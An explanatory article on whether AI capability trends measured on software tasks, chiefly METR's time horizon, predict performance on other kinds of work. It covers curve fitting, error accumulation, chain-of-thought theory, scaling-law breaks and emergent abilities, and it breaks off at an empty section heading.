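# Whether AI capability trends on one kind of task predict performance on others

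## The question and the measures used to answer it

AI capability trends are curves that researchers fit to the results of successive AI systems to describe how fast the systems improve and to estimate what later ones will do. The best-known curve comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

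The tasks behind that curve are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people have drawn much wider conclusions from it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the plot convinced many readers of an exponential advance in AI overall, and presumably of the returns on investing in it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the scenario *AI 2027* used growing horizons to forecast when an AI would match the best engineers at coding. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the line to the dates when the horizon would reach a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). It adds that these dates are extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products.

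METR does not assume that time horizons measured on software tasks carry over to other work, such as law, bookkeeping or running a laboratory. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI gives chess as an earlier example. A similar analysis of chess in the early 1990s would have given computers horizons of hours or even days, although they could not have done a day of office work. Epoch AI admits that converting chess ratings to hours is speculative.

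### Tasks and solution methods

A task family is a set of tasks of one kind, such as contest mathematics or operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. How broadly the families are defined affects the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working alone, had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Combining both in one "software" family would give a middling figure that fits neither. A capability trend relates performance in a family to something that grows, such as calendar time, the computation spent on training, or a general index like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. METR's line of horizons against release dates is one example.

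A language model can use different solution methods to reach an answer. Asked for 17 times 24, it may produce 408 at once. It may first write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps, such as 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two. Or it may run a line of Python and copy the result, which is tool use. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out right.

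Tool use needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further attempts. A simple scaffold for programming might run the tests after every edit and return the error messages to the model. METR tests a model and a scaffold together and calls the pair an agent. These additions require inference compute, the computation used to produce an answer rather than to train the model. Generating ten answers and keeping the most common one takes about ten times as much inference compute as generating one.

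METR's curve spans such changes of method, from GPT-2, a plain text predictor from 2019, to o3, a 2025 reasoning model with tools. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. So part of the rise in horizons came from models that had learned to notice a mistake and try something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a broader claim in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, because the company's figures on how well its models predict text show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The inference relies on one graph, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, another analyst, worries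 that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement.

If a change of method drove the gains, it matters where the new method works. Reinforcement learning is easiest on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, and these are common in coding and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far such progress carries over to work where success is harder to measure, such as choosing a new research direction.

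### The time horizon

METR's procedure first measures how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, the shortest of which take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading program run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals spent about 2,500 hours attempting most of the tasks. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and estimated the length where no such times existed. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as either a success or a failure.

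Success grows rarer as tasks grow longer. To describe the decline, the paper fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent completes a task, $t$ is the time a human takes to complete it, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each agent. When $t = h$, the difference of the logarithms is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

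Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, which is $h/4^{1/\beta}$ with natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. Epoch AI extended the same curve to 99% reliability and got a hundredfold reduction, but that figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on very little data. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a later note for METR that a real measurement at 99% would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. He added that even the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one. Because the two-parameter curve does not fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, better results on tasks that a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon.

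METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also explains that the 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

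Nguyen and Fithian restate the definition in a form that brings out its bearing on other kinds of work. Take a population of tasks $\mathcal{D}$, and let $p_j(t)$ be the success rate of AI system $j$ on tasks from $\mathcal{D}$ that take a person time $t$. The horizon at success rate $q$ is the length at which the curve passes through $q$:

$$\mathrm{th}_q(j) = p_j^{-1}(q)$$

A horizon is defined for a system on a particular set of tasks, so the same system will have a different horizon on another set, even when both are measured correctly.

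The definition also requires success to fall steadily as tasks take people longer, so the horizon is not very informative where success barely falls. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between success and human time in video understanding. They cite a similar result from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which measured success directly on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the American labour market instead of extrapolating from software. In that study, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

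The weak link between task length and success matters because it can turn a modest improvement in success rates into a steep trend in horizons. A rise from 60% to 70% success at a fixed length adds $0.44/\beta$ to $\log h$. With a $\beta$ of 1, that multiplies the horizon by about 1.6. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, where length hardly affects success, the same rise multiplies it by about 80.

Even within software, equal proportional increases in the time horizon need not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian re-fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

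The doubling time comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon plotted against release date. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), and 204 days for the 80% horizon. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite and still got 196 days over the full series. Recent progress looks faster, with a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models alone in the original data. Before its latest update, METR's plot showed a four-month doubling time, according to Newsroom America. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. In Newsroom America's summary, it finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

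### Level, rate and ranking

Suppose a forecaster has the trend in AI performance on software tasks and wants to use it to make a forecast about bookkeeping. The forecast could be about the level of performance (how well AI systems keep books on a given date), the rate of improvement (how fast they are getting better at it), or only the ranking of models (whether the model that programs better also keeps books better). People confuse these questions and often use evidence about one to answer another.

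Performance on one kind of task can predict the level, growth rate or ranking of models on another without predicting all three. Write $h_A$ for a model's horizon on software and $h_B$ for its horizon on bookkeeping. If $h_B = h_A/k$ for a constant $k$, both horizons grow at the same rate, but using the software horizon as an estimate for bookkeeping would be wrong by a factor of $k$. METR reports something like this from its comparison of domains, with similar exponential trends at very different levels; Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. If instead $\log h_B = r \log h_A - c$ with $r$ positive, models rank the same on both tasks, even if $r$ is 0.1 and $\log h_B$ grows only a tenth as fast as $\log h_A$. Growth rates can also match when rankings differ, for example if one company makes the best model for software and another makes the best for bookkeeping,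 while the record horizons on both grow at the same rate.

Level is the least certain of the three, even within software. Kwa's note gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues explain that a suite with easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which doesn't change the slope. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to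 test that.

How long a lagging task family takes to close a gap depends heavily on how fast its horizon doubles. Suppose the software horizon is 16 hours and another family's is 50 times shorter, a little over 19 minutes. The second family is then $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, doublings behind. If its horizon also doubles every four months, it reaches 16 hours in about 23 months. The table varies the second family's doubling time and keeps software's at four months.

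| Doubling time of the other family | Time until its horizon reaches 16 hours | Gap to software after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months | 50-fold |
| 7 months | 40 months | about 300-fold |
| 12 months | 68 months | 800-fold |
| No improvement | never | 3,200-fold |

We cannot tell from the software trend which row applies, and without knowing that, we cannot convert the gap into a date. Much of the disagreement over METR's curve is about this problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam grants that under exponential growth even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings. His case against the forecasts depends on a further claim, that the gap between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies is widening.

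The evidence on whether capability levels, rates of improvement and model rankings carry over from one kind of task to another comes from controlled experiments on models, correlations between their scores, and separate trends for different task families. Records of real work and forecasts whose target dates have passed provide a check from outside the benchmarks.

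## Why a fitted trend may or may not carry over to other tasks

A forecaster who has only the software trend needs a reason to expect bookkeeping to follow it. The usual reason is that one underlying ability drives performance on both. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use to compare test-takers and questions, expresses this idea in a formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

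Here $p$ is the probability of success, $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, and the slope $a$ determines how sharply $p$ rises with ability. Statisticians call $\theta$ a latent ability because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from scores on many tests. METR's time horizon is a special case, with $\log h$ as the ability, $\log t$ as the difficulty and $\beta$ as the slope.

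### One ability behind many scores

Suppose software tasks have a difficulty of 0, bookkeeping tasks have a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. If ability rises from 0 to 2, success on software goes from 50% to 88%, and success on bookkeeping goes from 5% to 27%. A forecaster could predict the bookkeeping figures from the software scores alone if the same ability $\theta$ determines success on both kinds of task and the slopes $a$ and difficulties $b$ stay fixed.

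Predicting how models rank on bookkeeping requires only that performance on both task families depends on the same $\theta$ and that both slopes are positive. Predicting how fast performance improves also requires the slope for bookkeeping, and predicting the level of performance requires both that slope and the difficulty of bookkeeping.

It is hard to confirm that a single ability drives scores on two kinds of task, because two separate abilities that have always improved together would produce the same pattern. For example, if AI companies trained each new model on more code and more ledgers, scores on coding and bookkeeping tasks would rise together. The two trends would diverge once the companies stopped adding ledgers, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier scores.

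METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compares benchmarks by how steeply models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. This slope was about the same for weak and strong models on METR's own software suite, LiveCodeBench's programming contests and a mock mathematics contest. It flattened as scores neared the top on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and VideoMME, a set of questions about videos. The best models did almost as well on the long tasks as on the short ones in those two benchmarks, so METR could not measure their time horizons reliably.

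Using the wrong slope distorts both the level and the rate of a trend. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average from its software suite. It tested this assumption on LiveCodeBench, where it could also estimate the real slope, which was much higher. Because OpenAI's o4-mini had a high score, the assumed slope greatly overstated its horizon, and it made the whole trend too steep.

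A trend may also fail to carry over if its measure of difficulty has little to do with what makes a task hard for AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolates that its accuracy would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Similarly, on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it.

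### When the method changes

The values of $a$ and $b$ describe a task as attempted by a particular method. If systems start using another method, the old values may stop applying, possibly in only one family.

Take an invented example in which $c$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that $c = 25$ means $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model that answers a mathematics problem directly succeeds with probability $\sigma(c - 26)$. If it writes out its steps, it succeeds with probability $\sigma(3(c - 24.5))$. Users care about results and choose whichever method works better, so the performance that everyone sees is

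$$p(c) = \max\big\{\sigma(c-26),\ \sigma(3(c-24.5))\big\}$$

A recall task, such as giving the birthplaces of minor painters, could have the same curve for direct answers, but writing out steps wouldn't help.

| Training compute, $c$ | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, stepwise | Mathematics, best method | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.8% | 0.06% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 23 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
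| 24 | 12% | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 25 | 27% | 82% | 82% | 27% |
| 26 | 50% | 99% | 99% | 50% |

The curves for the two methods cross at $c = 23.75$, where both give just under 10%. Up to that point, mathematics and recall have identical scores, so they correlate perfectly. Extending the trend to $c = 25$ gives 27% for both, which is right for recall but too low by a factor of three for mathematics. More data from below the crossing would improve the estimate of the direct curve but not of the stepwise one.

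A forecaster who also tested the stepwise method while it was still doing worse than the direct method would have some warning. Between $c = 22$ and $c = 23$, the stepwise method's odds of success rise twentyfold, while the direct method's rise less than threefold. But at $c = 22$ the stepwise method solves only about one problem in 1,800, so measuring its slope would take many thousands of attempts. The test is also possible only if someone has already thought of the method. And if a company later trains models to reason in steps, as OpenAI did with o1, the stepwise curve changes. A forecaster could instead treat reasoning as a multiplier on a model's base ability, but nobody can estimate that multiplier before someone has used the method.

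### Errors that accumulate over steps

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. He compared this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. If a task has $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole task, then

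$$p = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the probability of success falls to 50% after $n = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so at 138 steps it is 25%. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The model also explains why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, because halving the error rate per step doubles every horizon.

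If the agent now learns to catch and repair nine errors in ten, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% and the 50% horizon grows to about 690 steps. If it catches and repairs 99 in a hundred, the horizon is about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly points out that on benchmarks made of short tasks, a rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a plateau, although it makes tasks ten times longer feasible.

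The agent gets this tenfold gain only where it can notice its errors. A failing test reveals a programming mistake within seconds, but a wrong assumption in a legal memo may go unnoticed until a court rejects the argument. Two kinds of task, such as software and legal work, could therefore both start with horizons of 69 steps, and the same improvement in self-correction could raise the software horizon to 690 while leaving the legal one at 69. The software trend would then overstate both the horizon and its growth rate for legal work, even with the same agent doing both.

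Real success curves depart from Ord's model, and he has since changed his mind about it. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter $k$:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $s$ sets the scale. A $k$ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a $k$ below 1 means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. With a $k$ of 0.6, doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon lowers the success rate to 35%, compared with 25% under Ord's original model. High reliability is much harder to predict. The Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's logistic curve gives, and we can't tell from the data which is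 right.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape as Hamilton's curve, so the curve does not prove that agents become more reliable as they work. If half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%, average success is 79% at 10 steps and 46% at 100. A forecaster who assumed a single error rate would infer 2.3% per step from the 10-step tasks and 0.8% from the 100-step tasks. The inferred rate falls, although neither actual rate changes, because nearly all the successes at 100 steps are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and it fits METR's observation that GPT-5 always solved some of the tasks near its horizon and never solved others.

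Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a logistic horizon curve with a slope below 1 can occur whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter $k$ of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task can help estimate how an agent's failure rate changes as the task goes on. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the two chances would be equal. Zhao based the estimate on where the actual results fell between these extremes. In METR's original data, the estimates for the five frontier models suggested that the failure rate does not fall during a task and may well rise. In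 METR's later data, the answer depended on how the human times had been obtained. The method assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and knowledge they needed and measured how well they carried out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size alone did not eliminate this effect, but letting models think before acting reduced it.

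Whether a fitted curve carries over to another task family depends partly on what gives the curve its shape. If the shape comes from the suite's mixture of easy and hard tasks, it depends on the suite as much as on the agent. Bookkeeping, with a different mixture, would then need its own curve even if the agent made and repaired errors in exactly the same way.

### What written steps add

Writing out steps also lets a model carry out computations that are too long for a single pass. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that send text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but a calculation in which each operation depends on the previous one soon needs more layers than the model has. When a model writes a token (a word or part of a word) and reads it back, it starts another pass that can build on the last.

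*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how the number of steps grows with the length $n$ of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a path connects two points in a network |
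| About $n$ | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Some of these separations rest on unproved conjectures that complexity theorists believe. The positive results also assume a slightly modified architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier text. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a short chain of thought on a long problem may add very little.

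In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how a model's depth limits the number of operations it can do one after another when it writes no intermediate steps. With a chain of thought of $T$ written steps, it can do up to $T$. They trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), which a circuit can do in parallel because the numbers can be grouped in any way. The other three were combining a long sequence of rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit, where each stage seems to need the previous one. On these three, even shallow transformers succeeded with a chain of thought, while those without one needed great depth or failed.

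These positive results show that some setting of a transformer's weights can solve the problem, but training may not find it. The limits are stronger because they hold for every transformer, regardless of training. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, the model's accuracy cannot stay above that ceiling.

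He and colleagues tested this by asking small transformers to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60. On long sequences, a model that answers directly can do no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. Models trained to write the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the written reasoning lowered the scores of openly available reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This shows that these models relied on their written reasoning, but a model trained to answer directly might do as well, because nobody knows the ceiling for direct answers on these problems.

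Recall gains little from extra serial computation. If a model has stored a painter's birthplace, it can usually retrieve it in one pass, and if it hasn't, more reasoning won't produce it. Reasoning steps can still help with questions that combine facts, such as where a painter's teacher was born. A search tool would help much more, so a forecast for recall that still holds once models use chain of thought could fail when they gain access to the web. Li and colleagues note that chain of thought is highly effective for arithmetic and symbolic reasoning, as the theory would lead us to expect. Bookkeeping and law combine lookup with long calculations in which each step depends on earlier ones, in proportions that nobody has measured. The theory suggests which parts of such work will gain, but not how much.

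### Breaks beyond the data

A change of method is one way for a trend to bend. Researchers who study scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to training compute, data or model size, have found many bends of other origins and have built them into their curves. The standard scaling law is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several such lines smoothly together:

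$$y = A + B x^{-s_0}\, g_1(x)\, g_2(x) \cdots g_n(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \big[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{-s_i f_i}$$

Here $y$ is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and $x$ is the quantity that grows. $A$ is the limit that $y$ approaches, $B$ sets the starting height, and $s_0$ is the first slope. Each of the $n$ breaks has a location $d_i$, a change of slope $s_i$ and a width $f_i$, where a small $f_i$ means a sharp break. The factor $g_i(x)$ is almost exactly 1 when $x$ is far below $d_i$, so it has almost no effect there. When $x$ is far above $d_i$, the factor is close to $(x/d_i)^{-s_i}$, which makes the line steeper by $s_i$.

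Caballero and colleagues compared this curve with four older forms by fitting each to results from smaller training runs and using it to predict the results of larger ones. The curve gave the best predictions on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Accurate predictions are stronger evidence for the curve than a close fit, because a curve with enough breaks can fit almost any data.

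The formula also shows why measurements at smaller scales can't reveal a sharp break. Take one break with $s = 1$ and $f = 0.1$. At half the break's scale ($x = d/2$), $(x/d)^{1/f}$ is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, and the break changes the error by about 0.01%. No realistic measurement would detect that, so a fit to data up to that point contains no information about $d$ or $s$. Yet at $x = 10d$, the break has cut the error tenfold. A gentle break with $f = 1$ has already cut the error by a third at $x = d/2$.

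Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size, they could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points from 415 upwards. They conclude that if another sharp break lies well beyond the largest run, no current method can extrapolate past it.

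The choice of formula also affects which unexpected changes a forecast can allow for. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the prediction error of language models with the sum of two power laws. If both terms are positive, the one that shrinks more slowly eventually dominates and progress can only flatten out, so the curve cannot represent a sudden acceleration like the one in addition. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods produce a single best curve. A range of possible curves would better reflect the uncertainty, but if the data end before a sharp break, the width of that range depends on how likely the forecaster already thought a break was.

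A break in the trend for one task family can warn of a break in another if the same cause affects both. Because written steps transformed performance on contest mathematics, researchers have reason to expect a break in other serial work whose results a program can check. But they can't use the mathematics trend to predict when it will happen, because $d_i$, $s_i$ and $f_i$ have to be estimated separately for each task.

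## Experiments that scale models up and test many tasks

Researchers can check how far a trend extends by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting the results of larger ones, as Caballero and colleagues did with their curve. To test predictions across tasks, they leave some tasks out of the fit and predict performance on those. Training large models is expensive, so some researchers use models that others have trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), for instance, compares models from many families by their scores on standard tests instead of by compute.

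Most of these experiments use small models' scores on a task to predict a larger model's score on the same task. Predicting bookkeeping scores from software scores is harder, so if software scores at one scale can't predict software scores at the next, they are unlikely to predict bookkeeping scores.

### From compute to accuracy in two steps

Scores on individual tests are noisy, so many forecasters first predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Each time the model reads a token, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it had given to that token. The average loss usually falls smoothly as training compute $C$ grows:

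$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The second step converts loss into accuracy $Q$, often with an S-shaped curve:

$$Q(L) = Q_0 + \frac{1 - Q_0}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $Q_0$ is the score from guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between $Q_0$ and a perfect score, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

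The second step can magnify an error from the first. On a test with four answer choices, $Q_0$ is 0.25. If $k$ is 10, an error of 0.04 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points near $L_0$, but by less than half a point where the loss is 0.5 higher. So the prediction is most sensitive to errors in the loss where accuracy is improving fastest. The second step also has errors of its own. If all the small models score close to chance, their results contain almost no information about $L_0$ or $k$. And the loss depends on which text the researchers measure it on, so loss on web pages may not predict coding performance well.

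### Early predictions

The best-known prediction of a large model's ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). From models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code. It also predicted coding ability directly from compute, without going through the loss. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and the formula was

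$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the average runs over problems. OpenAI estimated $\alpha$ and $k$ from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before training ended, so it could not adjust the curve to the result.

The logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite, so the formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one that OpenAI plotted. OpenAI reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. A new ability would probably have been clearest on the 15 omitted problems.

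OpenAI also gave an example that simple extrapolation would have got wrong. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good one given its odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained one small neural network to predict scores across BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by researchers. The network predicted each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The data included 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks. When the researchers held out results at random, the typical error was below 5 points, and the network's predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ above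 0.95).

Results held out at random are easy to predict. If the data include a model's score on a task with one worked example and with three, the score with two is not hard to guess. Ye and colleagues therefore also held out all results for some model families on some tasks, and the $R^2$ fell to 86%. That is still high, but the network could learn how hard each task was from the results of other model families. A forecaster has no such results for a kind of work that nobody has tested. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested interpolation.

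They also looked for small sets of tasks that best predict scores on all the others. BIG-bench Hard, a widely used set of 24 difficult tasks, predicted those scores no better than 16 tasks picked at random. Predictions based on it ranked BIG-G, a two-billion-parameter model, above a GPT-3 model that scored higher on the full benchmark. The sets that predicted best were diverse, so a forecaster may learn more from a varied sample of tasks than from a larger number of hard ones.

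Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, measured how much averaging over tasks improves predictions in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). The study covers 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute. When Owen extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

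Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors on 24 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce the 18-point error to about $18/\sqrt{24}$, or 3.7 points. The actual figure of 6 suggests that the errors are partly correlated, although Owen's two figures come from different sets of tasks. A general index of AI capability can therefore rise smoothly while forecasts for single tasks are far off. With an error of 18 points, a task with a forecast success rate of 50% could have an actual rate of 32% or 68%.

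### The dispute over emergent abilities

One possible reason for such large errors is that some abilities appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that a jump may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability $q$, its score is $q^5$. As $q$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who scored the digits separately would see the steady rise and could predict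 the jump.

The jump still matters to people who use the model, because a bookkeeper can't enter a five-digit total with one wrong digit in the accounts. The finer measure gives earlier warning of the jump. Fine-tuning small models on the task can sometimes give the same warning.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024). A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%. It will answer correctly if every other option is below 30%, but it will still get the question wrong if it has also raised a wrong option to 35%.

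The choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier work that choosing the metric carefully can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes jumps that remain even with continuous metrics. If researchers train the same model from several random starting points, some runs may learn a task while others do not. Suppose the share of runs that learn it rises from 10% to 90% as models grow. The average over many runs rises gradually, but a company that can afford only one large run will get a model that either can do the task or can't.

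Jumps are also partly predictable. In the random hold-out test, Ye and colleagues got an $R^2$ of 0.94 on tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, compared with 0.95 on the others. The network accurately predicted performance on a modified arithmetic task with a sharp jump, probably because it had learned from the same jump in other models. It could also predict a jump accurately when its training data included a related task that had one, which supports the idea that a break in one task can help predict a break in another. But the network also predicted several jumps that didn't happen.

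### How often simple laws hold

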